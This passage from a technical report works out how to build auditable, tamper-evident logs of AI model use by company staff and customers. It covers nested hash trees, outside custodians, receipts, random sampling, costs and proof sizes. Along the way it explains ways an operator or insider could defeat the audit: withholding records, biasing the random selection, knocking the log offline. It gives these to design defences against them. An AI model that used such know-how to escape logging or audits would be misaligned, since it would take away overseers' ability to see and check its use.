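Grouping by session is more convenient for investigations, though. Dozens of calls arrive every second, so an epoch would mix many people's work, and one person's session would be spread over many epochs.

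### When the company withholds the inner records

If the company loses the records of session B, or says it has, the main log still contains the entry with top hash 68, and every proof for that entry still works. But nobody can find out what the hash covers. The company could have put 32 random bytes there from the start, and the log would have looked the same until somebody asked to open the session.

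This is the main drawback of nesting. In a log with one entry per call, deleting the text of a 500-call session still leaves 500 entries with times and token counts. With nested trees, deleting the inner records along with the text leaves a single 200-byte entry. Publishing the top hash on a blockchain doesn't help, because it preserves only the hash.

The surest remedy is to send a copy of the inner records to an outside party as they arrive. Emirdag's draft gives this job to an "Evidence Custodian" with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The custodian checks that each record continues the chain before accepting it, then returns a receipt. A separate department of the same company would be a poor substitute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that if the operator controls an append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

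The records contain no prompts, so they are much less sensitive to share than the text. In the staff-access case, they total about 1 GB a day. The text, at 40 GB a day, could go to the custodian in encrypted form. But if the company had the only key, destroying it would be as effective as deleting the text, so somebody else, such as a law firm or a regulator, should have a copy. Lawful deletions would then have to cover the custodian's copy of the text too, which makes it harder to disguise the destruction of evidence as a privacy request.

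A custodian can preserve only the entries it receives, so an auditor still needs an independent record to compare with the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor compares the agent's log with the records of the mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through.

The server can return a signed receipt with each answer, containing the hash of the call's record and a promise to include it in the session's tree by the next interim entry. Certificate logs similarly return a timestamp before they add a certificate. If the company later leaves out a call, a user with the receipt can prove it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests receipts for automated policy decisions, notes that a dishonest signer can still suppress a record before issuing any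 receipt, or show different histories to people who never compare them.

Receipts work well for customers in a dispute with the company, but an insider who wants to hide something will delete them. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), when an agent uses an outside service, that service signs and issues the receipt instead. A company's code store could do the same each time an agent changed a file, and the receipts would help show which session's records were missing. But someone who only asked the model questions would leave no such receipts, and an empty list could mean either that an agent was idle or that it was working outside the system.

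**Random demands.** An auditor can also choose sessions at random and require the company to open them within, for example, an hour. The auditor has to choose after the company has published the top hashes, so the company can't prepare only the sessions the auditor will ask for. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking AI models run by many independent computers, follows this order. It computes the random choice from a hash of everyone's published top hashes, so nobody knows the choice in advance.

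That method is unsafe when one company produces all the hashes. Suppose it selects a tenth of the day's sessions and the company wants to keep ten of them out of the selection. The chance that a selection misses all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the first selection included any of them, the company could change a salt in the last session and recompute the selection until it missed all ten, which would take about three tries on average. The random number should come from outside the company, for example from the auditor or a public source, after the company has signed the tree head. *PoGO* (2025), a scheme for checking AI training, uses a random number from a later point in a blockchain.

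Random demands are good at finding widespread losses. If 1% of the 100,000 staff sessions on a given day were missing, opening 300 at random would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one gap. If only one session were missing, the chance of finding it would be 0.3%. Concentrating the demands on sensitive models improves the chance. If 50 people with access to an unreleased model together started 1,000 sessions a day, opening 100 of them would give a 10% chance of finding a single missing session.

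The auditor can also generate some of the sessions. In Guo and colleagues' system, the auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer, then identifies itself after receiving the answers and demands proof. An auditor of a nested log could keep the receipts from such requests and ask the company to open the sessions containing those requests. This works for a consumer service, but inside a company the auditor would need accounts that looked like real staff accounts.

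For staff use, the records are small enough that the auditor doesn't need to sample them. A program could download all 5 million each day, rebuild every session's tree and compare the top hashes with the main log. The auditor would then make random demands only for the text. The whole service produces about 500 GB of records a day, so an auditor may well prefer to sample both the records and the text.

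## Storing and writing the log: size, speed and money

Nested trees keep the main log small, but the company still has to store a record of every call, along with the prompts and answers, and write the entries as fast as they arrive. Certificate logs have already had trouble with both storage and write speed.

### How Let's Encrypt outgrew its databases

Porada's *How Let's Encrypt Runs CT Logs* describes the storage plan for Oak, a certificate log that Let's Encrypt opened in 2019. The engineers allowed 1 TB for every 100 million entries and expected 1 billion entries in each one-year shard, or 10 TB per shard. They stored the data in a relational database (one that organises data in tables), with a little spare room and a second copy in case the first failed. They also ran an equivalent log for testing.

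Let's Encrypt's log grew faster than planned. By 2025, each shard covered only six months but still took up 7 to 10 TB, according to Aas (2025) in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. A test log had failed when it reached its database software's limit of 16 TiB (about 17.6 TB). Monitors that tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded the database, and when Let's Encrypt restricted their download speed, the monitors took longer to find bad certificates. The yearly cloud bill was approaching seven figures, and Aas says the database was the biggest reason.

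MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes this. MerkleMap runs a certificate database and has its own competing log software. It calculates that 20 TB of database storage costs only $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price of $0.115 per GB a month. Even with large servers and several copies, it thinks the database should cost no more than $200,000, and it suspects that most of the bill was for sending data to monitors.

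The storage figure is too low because Porada described two logs with two copies each, and four copies would cost about $110,000. Aas was also blaming the whole database, including its expensive servers, not just the disks. But MerkleMap is probably right that bandwidth mattered. Older logs sent out 1 to 2 gigabits a second, which would cost $200,000 to $400,000 a year at an assumed 5 cents per GB. Let's Encrypt hasn't published an itemised bill, so outsiders can't settle the argument.

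### Replacing the database with plain files

Let's Encrypt's new logs use Sunlight, a program by Valsorda that stores a log as ordinary files called tiles. Each tile contains either 256 entries or 256 neighbouring hashes from one level of the tree. Since 256 is 2⁸, the eight levels above a tile of hashes can be computed from it, so the log only has to store every eighth level.

If each tile held four hashes, the first tile of the eight-entry tree from the first section would contain 14, 62, 35 and 80, and the second 27, 51, 93 and 45. A third would contain 83 and 72, which summarize the first two tiles. Nobody needs to store 76, 65, 38 or 94, because a reader can recompute them. With real tiles, the upper levels add only 0.4% to the space the leaf hashes take up.

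A full tile never changes, so any web server can serve it and caches around the world can keep copies. The operator can also keep tiles in object storage, a cloud service that stores files cheaply and has no database to maintain.

Valsorda (2025), in *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, published the costs of a log that runs this way on one second-hand server. The hardware cost £5,250, and hosting and support cost £500 a month. If the hardware cost is spread over several years, the total is £7,760 ($10,350) a year. The server's host, benjojo, expects the log to cost about a fiftieth as much as established logs in the big commercial clouds. McPherrin, in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, says more cautiously that Let's Encrypt's new logs may cost more than Tuscolo, though far less than the old ones.

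Tuscolo was bigger than it needed to be. *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that in April 2026 it was using two processor cores, 300 MB of memory and 260 GiB of disk. By June it was using 314 GiB of disk. The updated advice in Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* is to start with 1 TB and have a plan for 3 TB. That allows for shards of 2 billion entries at no more than about 1.4 KB an entry, compared with the 10 KB Porada had allowed.

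Let's Encrypt has closed its old logs. It stopped adding to Oak in December 2025, and *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that the last shards would shut down after February. Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Let's Encrypt Willow2025h1b* now lists them as retired. In November 2025, *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping Chrome's rule that every certificate must have a timestamp from at least one older-style log, because operators had adopted the new type so quickly.

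### A year of entries

The costs below assume 200 bytes per entry, plus the 32-byte hash that a tiled log stores for each one. They are for keeping one full year's entries and hashes for 12 months. The prices per GB a month are $0.015 from Cloudflare's *R2 pricing* and Amazon's standard rates of $0.021 to $0.023, as listed by Toor of the storage company Cloudian.

| Log | Entries | Size of entries | Leaf hashes | Cloudflare, per year | Amazon, per year |
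|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service, per call | 912 billion | 183 TB | 29 TB | $38,000 | $56,000 |
| Whole service, per session | 91 billion | 18 TB | 2.9 TB | $3,800 | $5,800 |
| Staff access, per call | 1.8 billion | 365 GB | 58 GB | $76 | $117 |
| Staff access, per session | 36.5 million | 7.3 GB | 1.2 GB | $1.50 | $2.30 |

Writing one entry when a session opens and another when it closes would double the per-session figures. If the company nests the calls under session entries, it also needs the per-call space in its private store.

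Cloud providers also charge for each file written; Cloudflare charges $4.50 per million. The whole service would fill about 3.6 billion tiles of entries a year and as many tiles of hashes. Writing them would add $32,000 a year to the cost of the per-call log, nearly as much as the storage.

For staff access, the writing fee depends on how often the operator publishes a tree head. At 58 calls a second, a tile takes more than four seconds to fill, so an operator who publishes every second has to save partly filled tiles each time. This costs about $500 a year in writing fees, compared with about $75 a year for publishing once a minute. These sums are too small to influence a decision, though they are higher than one would guess from 365 GB of data.

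Amazon's storage class for rarely used files costs about half as much per GB as its standard class, but according to AWS's *Amazon S3*, it charges for at least 128 KB per file. A tile of 256 entries is only 51 KB, so the company would pay for two and a half times its real size, which is more expensive than keeping it in the standard class. Tiles of hashes are 8 KB, so the company would pay for 16 times their real size. The operator should pack old tiles into larger files before moving them to the cheaper class.

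Compression would help less here than it does with certificate logs, where it helps a good deal because certificates repeat a lot of text. Two commitments and the hash of the previous entry take up 96 of each entry's 200 bytes, and they look like random data, which doesn't compress.

### Keeping the prompts and answers

The text takes up far more space than the log. The next table assumes four bytes per token and Cloudflare's storage price. The last row uses the 21 KB per exchange from the more realistic test of VCT, the design for verifiable chat records described in the previous section.

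| Text to keep | Average per call | Size of a year's text | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access, each piece of text once | 2,000 tokens (8 KB) | 14.6 TB | $2,600 |
| Staff access, full history with every call | 51,000 tokens (204 KB) | 372 TB | $67,000 |
| Whole service, short chats | 1,000 tokens (4 KB) | 3.65 PB | $657,000 |
| Whole service, long exchanges | 21 KB | 19 PB | $3.4 million |

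Images, audio and uploaded files would add to these totals. The company can reduce the totals by compressing the text, as long as it does so before encrypting it.

For the whole service, logging one entry per session instead of one per call saves about $63,000 a year in storage and writing fees, less than a tenth of the cost of keeping even the short chats. In the staff-access case it saves almost nothing. An AI company probably already keeps much of the chat text so that users can reopen old chats, but may delete it sooner than an investigator would like.

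### Why entries need a single order

Each entry has a numbered position that affects the top hash. If two servers each added a different entry as number 1,001, they would create two trees with different top hashes, and anyone who saw both would take them as proof of cheating. The log therefore needs a component, called the sequencer, to put the entries in order.

Running two sequencers by accident is a danger, for instance when a server seems dead, somebody starts a replacement, and the original recovers. Before Sunlight publishes a new tree head, it checks that the latest saved one is still the one it started from, and it stops if another copy of the program has already saved a newer one. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* says that this takes much less work than the old system, in which several machines elected one to be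 the writer.

Each time a sequencer updates the log, it has to save the changed tiles, sign a tree head and make sure that everything is on disk, however few entries are waiting. On Tuscolo, an update typically takes 41 milliseconds. If each entry needed its own update, the log could accept only about 24 entries a second. Tuscolo instead collects entries for a second and adds them all at once, so one signature can cover hundreds of them.

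When Cloudflare built its own log program, Azul, it found that a sequencer is easily overloaded. In the first version, one process received all the requests and also updated the tree. With 100 requests a second, it would have had to switch between 101 tasks. This version handled only 20 to 30 entries a second, while Cloudflare's existing log was handling about 70. The engineers then added helper processes that gather requests and pass them on in groups. After that, Azul could accept more than 500 a second, and each request typically took one to two seconds.

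If the log updates every T seconds and entries arrive at random, the average delay is

T/2 + time for the update

With T = 1, an entry waits half a second on average before the update begins. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) reported about 0.7 seconds in total, and 1.5 at most.

Longer intervals don't keep making the log faster. IPng Networks (2025), in *Certificate Transparency - Part 2 - Sunlight*, tried three settings on one server while sending it more entries than it could handle:

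| Time between updates | Entries a second | 99% of requests finished within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6,440 | 1.9 seconds |
| 0.2 seconds | 4,400 | 1.9 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 4,855 | 3.6 seconds |

The shortest interval was the fastest, although it used the disk more. Even at that interval, an update would cover more than 600 entries, so larger batches would gain little. With only 100 requests a second and the 0.2-second setting, 99% of requests finished within 0.23 seconds.

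### Promising to log an entry, or logging it first

The original certificate logs did not make anyone wait, because their signed timestamp was only a promise to add the certificate within 24 hours, the maximum merge delay. They usually took far less time. But a log that accepts 300 entries a second and can add only 250 will be 24 hours behind after five days and start to miss the deadline. A power failure can also make a log miss it, as Cloudflare found in November 2023 when it lost the data centre that ran its logs. Browsers may stop trusting a log that misses the deadline, and Aas reports that several important logs have done so.

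Sunlight removes the promise by holding each request until the certificate is in the tree, then returning a timestamp that includes the entry's position. If the server crashes before that, the certificate authority has no receipt and tries again or uses another log. MerkleMap says its software also adds entries without a merge delay while keeping the older interface, so the improvement doesn't depend on tiles.

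Boneff and Ng (2025), in *Running production-grade logs safely with Tessera*, advise designers of new logs not to use promises of inclusion at all, which rules out the receipts described in the previous section. The advice applies especially well to staff logs, where the person holding the receipt may be the insider.

The alternative is to withhold each answer until its entry is in the tree. A chat user would hardly notice a delay of 0.7 seconds per call, but a 50-call agent run would take 35 seconds longer, and an agent that makes 5,000 calls a day would lose almost an hour. The company could avoid most of the delay by logging the request when it arrives, while the model is still working on the answer. But this takes two entries per call and gives the company about a second to alter the answer before it is logged. With a nested log, the server could instead hold the answer until an outside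 custodian confirms that it has the call's record, so that not every call has to go in the main log.

### How fast current software can write

Google's open-source team wrote Tessera, a library for building tiled logs of any kind, and TesseraCT, a certificate log based on it. The rates below come from Transparency.dev's *Tessera Storage Performance*, Cloudflare, and two rounds of tests by the Swiss company IPng Networks. *Certificate Transparency - Part 1 - TesseraCT* (IPng Networks, 2025) reports the first round. The last column gives the number of separate logs needed to handle the whole service's 28,900 calls a second.

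| Software and storage | Tested by | Entries a second | Compared with 58 a second | Logs for the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessera, free cloud machine with its own database | Transparency.dev | 300 | 5 times | 97 |
| TesseraCT, object storage and a database | IPng Networks | 400 | 7 times | 73 |
| Azul, Cloudflare's network | Cloudflare | 500 | 9 times | 58 |
| Tessera, free cloud machine with plain files | Transparency.dev | 1,600 | 27 times | 19 |
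| Tessera, two hard disks | Transparency.dev | 2,900 | 50 times | 10 |
| Sunlight, solid-state disks | IPng Networks | 4,400 | 76 times | 7 |
| Tessera, fast solid-state disks | Transparency.dev | 10,500 | 181 times | 3 |
| TesseraCT, solid-state disks | IPng Networks | 12,000 | 207 times | 3 |

In Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here*, IPng Networks mentions 18,000 entries a second for the library alone, which would reduce the number of logs needed to two.

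Every set-up in the table, including a free Google cloud machine, could log each call in the staff-access case. If the staff ran longer agent sessions and made 579 calls a second, only the three slowest set-ups would fail to keep up. In Transparency.dev's tests, the average time for an entry to reach the tree ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds.

The choice of storage can matter more than the choice of machine. TesseraCT wrote 30 times as many entries to local disks as it could safely write to IPng's object storage and database. Sunlight made far fewer requests, so it reached 4,200 entries a second on the same kind of object storage, with a few errors.

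Most of these programs also do work that a log of model use could skip. They check for duplicate certificates, and turning that check off raised Tessera's rate on hard disks from 1,600 to 2,900 a second. A log of model use doesn't need the check, because every call is a separate event and retries should be recorded too. Certificate logs must also verify where each certificate came from and sign a separate timestamp for it. At 12,000 a second, TesseraCT was using nearly all of the processor, while the disks had capacity to spare.

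Hashing is fast enough for this log. In *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026) built hash trees from more than 130,000 records a second on one workstation, using ordinary Python. That is over four times the rate of the whole service, although a real log must also save its data and survive crashes.

At one entry per call, the service would need several logs, each for a different group of accounts. Three would be enough on average, but usage varies over the day, so six would be safer. The operator could combine the logs' top hashes in a small tree and publish a single tree head. If the operator instead logged one entry when each session opens and one when it closes, the rate would fall to 5,800 entries a second, which one good server could handle.

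### When the log stops working

Browsers expect a certificate log to be available 99% of the time, which allows almost 22 hours of downtime in three months. In the discussion of Valsorda's announcement, Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, called the single server Sunlight's weak point. Valsorda answered that certificate authorities can turn to other logs. An AI company with only one log has nowhere else to send its entries, and its staff would make about 4.6 million calls in 22 hours.

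If the model keeps answering when the log is down, an insider has a reason to break the log. Flooding it with harmless queries might be enough, because Tessera rejects new entries when too many are waiting and tells the sender to try again later. But staff will soon ask for a way to bypass the log if the model stops every time the log does. A reasonable compromise is to keep a second log server ready, which Tessera supports, let the model servers save records on their own disks for a few minutes, and stop the model if the log is still down after that.

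Backups don't solve the problem either. If the operator restores last night's copy after a disk failure, the log loses every entry made since then and no longer matches the tree heads that auditors hold. The auditors can't tell this accident from a deliberate deletion. Valsorda therefore calls backups useless for a certificate log and recommends redundant disks and error-correcting memory. If a company suspects its own insiders, different people should also control the copies, so that one person can't destroy them all and report a hardware fault.

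## Proof sizes and the work of checking the log

An auditor needs a proof of about a kilobyte to check one entry against a tree head, even in a log of 900 billion entries, and proofs barely get longer as the log grows. A monitor has to download the whole log to find out what it contains, so the monitor's work grows in proportion to the number of entries.

### How long a proof is

An inclusion proof has one hash for each level of the tree below the top. Each level has half as many hashes as the one beneath it, so for a log of n entries

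inclusion proof ≤ log₂ n, rounded up, × 32 bytes

The eight-entry tree in the first section had three such levels, and the proof for entry 6 had three hashes. When n isn't a power of two, some entries have shorter proofs. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives an example with seven entries, where the last one has no neighbour on the bottom level, so its proof has two hashes instead of three.

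A consistency proof can need one hash more:

consistency proof ≤ (log₂ n, rounded up, + 1) × 32 bytes

The toy tree shows where the extra hash comes from. Suppose an auditor saved the top hash, 73, when the log had only three entries. That hash was computed from 76 and 35. To show that the eight-entry log only adds to the three-entry log, the operator supplies 35, 80, 76 and 72.

1. 76 and 35 give 228 + 245 = 473, so 73, the old top hash.
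2. 35 and 80 give 105 + 560 = 665, so 65.
3. 76 and 65 give 228 + 455 = 683, so 83.
4. 83 and 72 give 249 + 504 = 753, so 53, the new top hash.

Three of these hashes (80, 76 and 72) are the inclusion proof for entry 3. The fourth, 35, is the hash of entry 3, which the auditor can't compute without a copy of the entry. Many consistency proofs are much shorter. If the auditor had saved the top hash at four entries (83), the operator would only have to send one hash, 72.

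Here are the maximum sizes after one year, with one entry per session or one per call:

| Log | Entries | Inclusion proof | Consistency proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access, per session | 36.5 million | 26 hashes, 832 bytes | 27 hashes, 864 bytes |
| Staff access, per call | 1.8 billion | 31 hashes, 992 bytes | 32 hashes, 1,024 bytes |
| Whole service, per session | 91 billion | 37 hashes, 1,184 bytes | 38 hashes, 1,216 bytes |
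| Whole service, per call | 912 billion | 40 hashes, 1,280 bytes | 41 hashes, 1,312 bytes |

The largest log has 25,000 times as many entries as the smallest, but its inclusion proofs are only 14 hashes longer. Those 14 hashes take 448 bytes, the same as a complete proof in *Right to History*'s test with 10,000 entries. If a single log held ten years of the whole service's calls, each proof would need 44 hashes.

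When a log is served as tiles, the reader downloads more data than the formula gives, because it has to fetch whole tiles to get the hashes it needs. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) puts the download at about 24 KB for a log of 100 million records. That is still small, and the reader can keep the upper tiles for the next proof.

Proofs are an inefficient way to check every entry, though. At 1,280 bytes, a proof is more than six times as long as the 200-byte entry it covers. Separate proofs for one day of calls across the whole service would total 3.2 TB, while the entries themselves total 500 GB. An auditor who wants to check every entry should therefore download them all and rebuild the tree.

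### Proving one call in a nested log

With one entry per session, an auditor checking a single call in the whole-service case needs 37 hashes to connect the session's entry to the tree head and 4 more to connect the call to the session. The 4 is log₂ 10, or 3.3, rounded up, for a session of 10 calls. The total is 41 hashes, or 1,312 bytes, compared with 40 hashes in a log with one entry per call. The auditor also needs the session's 200-byte entry.

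Grouping saves nothing here because the two trees together have to distinguish the same number of calls. If n calls are divided into sessions of k calls each,

log₂(n/k) + log₂ k = log₂ n

For the whole service, this is 36.4 + 3.3 = 39.7. Rounding the sum up gives 40 hashes, and rounding each part up gives 41. In the staff-access case, a call in a 50-call session needs 26 + 6 = 32 hashes instead of 31. Grouping makes the main log 10 or 50 times smaller but leaves the proof of a single call about the same length.

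Giving each session a single log entry helps an auditor who wants to check a whole session. For a staff session, the auditor can download the 50 call records, rebuild the inner tree and check its entry with 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. In a log with one entry per call, those 50 records would be scattered among the 104,000 that the staff produce in half an hour. Proving that all 50 are in the log would take roughly 570 hashes, or 18 KB, even if the operator sent each shared hash only once.

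### Crosby and Wallach's 3 KB proofs

The tree-based log goes back to Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They wanted to catch an operator who rewrites the log, including an insider with high-level access to the logging system. With the hash chains of earlier designs, proving that a randomly chosen event was present in a log of 80 million took an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 MB. (The 2.6 GB given earlier for a chain is for the oldest event, with 32-byte hashes instead of their 20-byte ones.)

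Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and filled it with four million system messages from their department's servers, replayed 20 times to make 80 million events. Proofs for random events averaged 3,100 bytes. The simple formula gives only 540 bytes, because log₂ of 80 million is 26.3, which rounds up to 27 hashes of 20 bytes each.

Part of the difference comes from the kind of hash each design puts in a proof. A hash over a complete block of two, four or eight entries never changes, but the hashes that join incomplete blocks at the right-hand edge of the tree change as the log grows. When the toy log had six entries, its top hash was 15, and that hash was gone from the tree once entries 7 and 8 were added. Crosby and Wallach use only permanent hashes, so each proof must also include the pieces for rebuilding the right-hand edge, which can double its length to 54 hashes. Proofs in *Transparent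 Logs for Skeptical Clients* can double in the same way, because the server stores only permanent hashes. The IETF's method allows temporary hashes in a proof, so the proof's length stays within the simple formula.

The prototype also attaches 20 bytes of searchable information to every hash, such as the time range and source servers of the events below it. At 40 bytes each, the 54 hashes and their attached information take up 2,160 bytes. Formatting and the event itself probably account for most of the rest. Ordinary compression halved the proofs, which would be impossible if they contained only hashes.

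The prototype could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries from anywhere in the log, because it had to read from disk. At 32 a second, proofs for one day's 100,000 staff sessions would take 52 minutes. Investigations will often involve old entries, so a company should test its proof server on those.

### What a monitor has to download

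Someone who only wants to check that the operator has not rewritten the log needs very little data. With a new tree head every minute, the whole service would produce 1,440 consistency proofs a day, totaling at most 1.9 MB. But these proofs don't show what the entries contain.

A monitor has to examine every entry at least once, even if only a few are relevant to it. As transparency.dev explains, an ordinary log can't prove that it has returned all the entries that match a search. An operator who wanted to hide an insider's sessions could leave them out of the results, and the remaining entries would still have valid proofs. Google expects ordinary clients to check proofs themselves, and only a few dedicated auditors to download the full data.

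For the whole service, at one 200-byte entry per call, the download is

- 2.5 billion × 200 bytes = 500 GB a day
- 500 GB × 8 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds = 46 Mbit/s

| Log | Download per day | Steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access, per session | 20 MB | 0.002 Mbit/s |
| Staff access, per call | 1 GB | 0.09 Mbit/s |
| Whole service, per session | 50 GB | 4.6 Mbit/s |
| Whole service, per call | 500 GB | 46 Mbit/s |

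The staff log is small enough for an auditor to follow over a phone connection. Many home internet connections could handle even 46 Mbit/s, but the operator has to send that much to every monitor. Ten monitors would take 460 Mbit/s, within the 400 to 800 Mbit/s that Valsorda reported for his Tuscolo certificate log in June 2026. At the 5 cents per GB assumed earlier, each monitor would cost the operator about $9,100 a year.

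Storing and searching the entries takes more equipment. *Merklemap runs a 16TB PostgreSQL* (Willison, 2025) describes a certificate search engine whose 16 TB database has more than 100 billion rows. Each copy of the database needs about €28,000 of hardware, including 96 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. The database adds 150,000 rows a second, about five times the rate of the whole service's calls. A similar database could therefore keep up with new entries, but a year of calls would produce about nine times as many entries as MerkleMap's database has rows.

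Certificate monitors have fallen behind on much smaller logs because log operators limited how fast the monitors could read entries. Stradling (2025) reported in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* that the search service crt.sh had a backlog of around 90 million entries from the Yeti2025 log in April 2025. Another monitor was reading about 70 entries a second but needed to read about 120 to keep up, so its backlog of 100 million was growing by more than 4 million a day. Some monitors got round the limits by spreading their requests over several internet addresses.

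A monitor that can barely keep pace with a log takes a long time to catch up after an interruption. *Rate Limiting Issues with DigiCert CT Logs* (Le Bihan, 2025) describes a log that grew by about 45 entries a second. Each request returned at most 256 entries, and the operator appeared to allow between 0.15 and 0.18 requests a second. Even at the upper limit, a monitor could read only about 46 entries a second, so it would need more than a day to catch up after an hour offline.

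In the Yeti2025 discussion, Matt Palmer, who used to run a certificate log, proposed requiring operators to let a single address read the log at some multiple of its growth rate. He pointed out that certificate authorities have a strong reason to pay for writing capacity, since they need it to issue certificates, but little reason to pay for reading capacity. An AI company has even less reason to help outsiders read a log of its own staff's activity. The auditor's agreement with the company should therefore set a minimum reading speed. At four times the growth rate, a monitor that missed a day could catch up in eight hours.

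### Reading a random sample

After downloading the entries, a person or program still has to read the text behind them. In the staff-access case, that text amounts to 10 billion tokens a day, even counting each piece only once. An auditor may decide to read only a random sample.

Suppose the log has n entries, m of them are bad, and the auditor reads s at random. Each bad entry has a chance of s/n of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − s/n. The chance that the auditor finds at least one is therefore about

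1 − (1 − s/n)ᵐ

This treats the bad entries as if they escaped independently. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), on checking compressed AI models for tampering, gives the exact version. It counts the samples that contain no bad entry and divides by the number of all possible samples:

1 − C(n − m, s) / C(n, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For large logs, the difference is negligible. With a 10% sample and five bad entries, the approximation gives 41.0%. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) lists an exact value of 41.6% for a set of 100 entries and 41.0% for 10,000.

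To find the sample needed for a 95% chance of detection, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for the share of the log:

s/n = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Bad calls in a day | Share to read | Staff access | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4.75 million calls | 2.4 billion calls |
| 5 | 45% | 2.25 million | 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 26% | 1.3 million | 650 million |
| 100 | 3% | 148,000 | 74 million |
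| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15,000 | 7.5 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,500 | 750,000 |

If a log of n calls contains m bad ones, and m is at least ten, the auditor has to sample roughly 3n/m calls. A small sample is enough when misuse is widespread, because the auditor has many chances to hit a bad call. If there is only one bad call, the auditor's chance of finding it equals the share of the log in the sample.

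The method comes from checks on stored files. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues used random samples to check, without downloading all of a client's data, that a server still held it. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) tested the expected detection rates on 1,000 stored objects. A sample of 300 found at least one corrupted object 97% of the time when ten were corrupted, but had a 30% chance when only one was.

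Sampling whole sessions can require an auditor to read far more of the log than sampling individual calls. Suppose insiders make 100 bad calls in a day, 20 in each of five sessions. An auditor who samples calls needs to read 3% of the log, or 148,000 calls. For the same chance of detection, an auditor who samples sessions needs to read 45% of the 100,000 sessions, which contain 2.25 million calls. This is 15 times as many calls, because only five sessions contain bad ones.

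Sampling calls works only if each bad call looks bad by itself. A request to "make the second version harder to notice" might refer to a hidden loyalty in a model or to a scratch in a photograph, and the reviewer would have to read the earlier calls to find out. A reasonable method is to sample individual calls and read the whole session whenever one looks odd. Even 148,000 calls contain about 300 million tokens of new text, so a program would have to read them first.

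Reviewers also miss some bad calls. If a reviewer recognises a bad call only half the time, the auditor has to read twice as much of the log, or 6% if it contains 100 bad calls and 90% if it contains five. If it contains four, reading the entire log once gives a 94% chance of noticing at least one.

Repeated misuse gives the auditor more chances to catch an insider. If an insider runs one bad session every day and the auditor opens 3% of sessions, the chance of finding at least one bad session reaches 95% after about 100 days. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies spot checks to companies that train and run models for customers, argues that even modest sampling deters cheating because one detection permanently destroys trust. This is persuasive for a company that would have to cheat thousands of times to save much money. But an insider who needs only one session to copy a model's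 weights faces a 3% risk of being caught, and may accept it.

**Agreeing on the sample.** If several auditors run the selection together so that none of them controls it, they must all use the same random number. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* tested three servers with a live public source of random numbers. Without a shared reference point, the servers picked different rounds of numbers in 7 of 60 trials when their timing varied by half a second, and in all 60 when it varied by three seconds. Adding a reference point to each request prevented these mismatches, but the servers then rejected some requests.

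### Choosing entries by user, purpose or model

As with random demands to open sessions, focusing on a sensitive model makes rare misuse easier to find. Suppose staff ran 1,000 sessions with an unreleased model in a day, and the auditor has reason to think all five bad sessions were among them. The 45% sample is then 450 sessions instead of 45,000. Reading all 1,000 would take 1% of the effort of reading all 100,000 sessions from that day.

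For this, the auditor needs fields that sort the entries before anybody opens the text. The sample entry has three suitable ones, but none is enough by itself:

| Select by | Field in the entry | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| User | Account pseudonym | The private table that links a person's pseudonyms from month to month |
| Purpose | Purpose code | The grant of access that the code points to |
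| Model | Hash of the model version and system prompt | A list of every setup that uses the model |

The list of setups could be awkward to maintain, because each new system prompt produces a new hash. A separate 32-byte hash for the model alone would make selection easier but increase the entry to 232 bytes.

The company's servers should fill in these fields from its access records. If users typed in their own purpose, an insider planning a cyberattack would enter "bug fixing", and the auditor's selection would miss that entry. If the operator uses one entry per session, the server also has to start a new session when the user changes model or purpose, because otherwise one code would cover two models or purposes.

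An auditor of staff use can download the whole log and pick out the relevant entries without having to trust the company's search results. An auditor of the whole service may find it convenient to ask the company for the matching entries, but then needs proof that none are missing.

Crosby and Wallach put the searchable information into the tree, so that an auditor can check that a search has returned every matching entry. Suppose the server flags every call to an unreleased model. It also flags each node of the tree that has a flagged entry below it, and includes the flags in the hashes. If only entry 6 of the toy log is flagged, the operator sends that entry with its three neighbouring hashes, which cover entry 5, entries 7 and 8, and entries 1 to 4. All three are unflagged, so the auditor knows that no other entry has a flag. The method also works with numbers. If each node records the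 largest token count below it, the auditor can ask for every call above 100,000 tokens and check that none is missing.

The operator has to choose the searchable fields when the log starts, because they are part of every hash. These fields also make proofs longer. A purpose code takes 4 bytes in a single entry, but a node higher in the tree could need a list of all the codes below it, and near the top that list would contain nearly every code in use.

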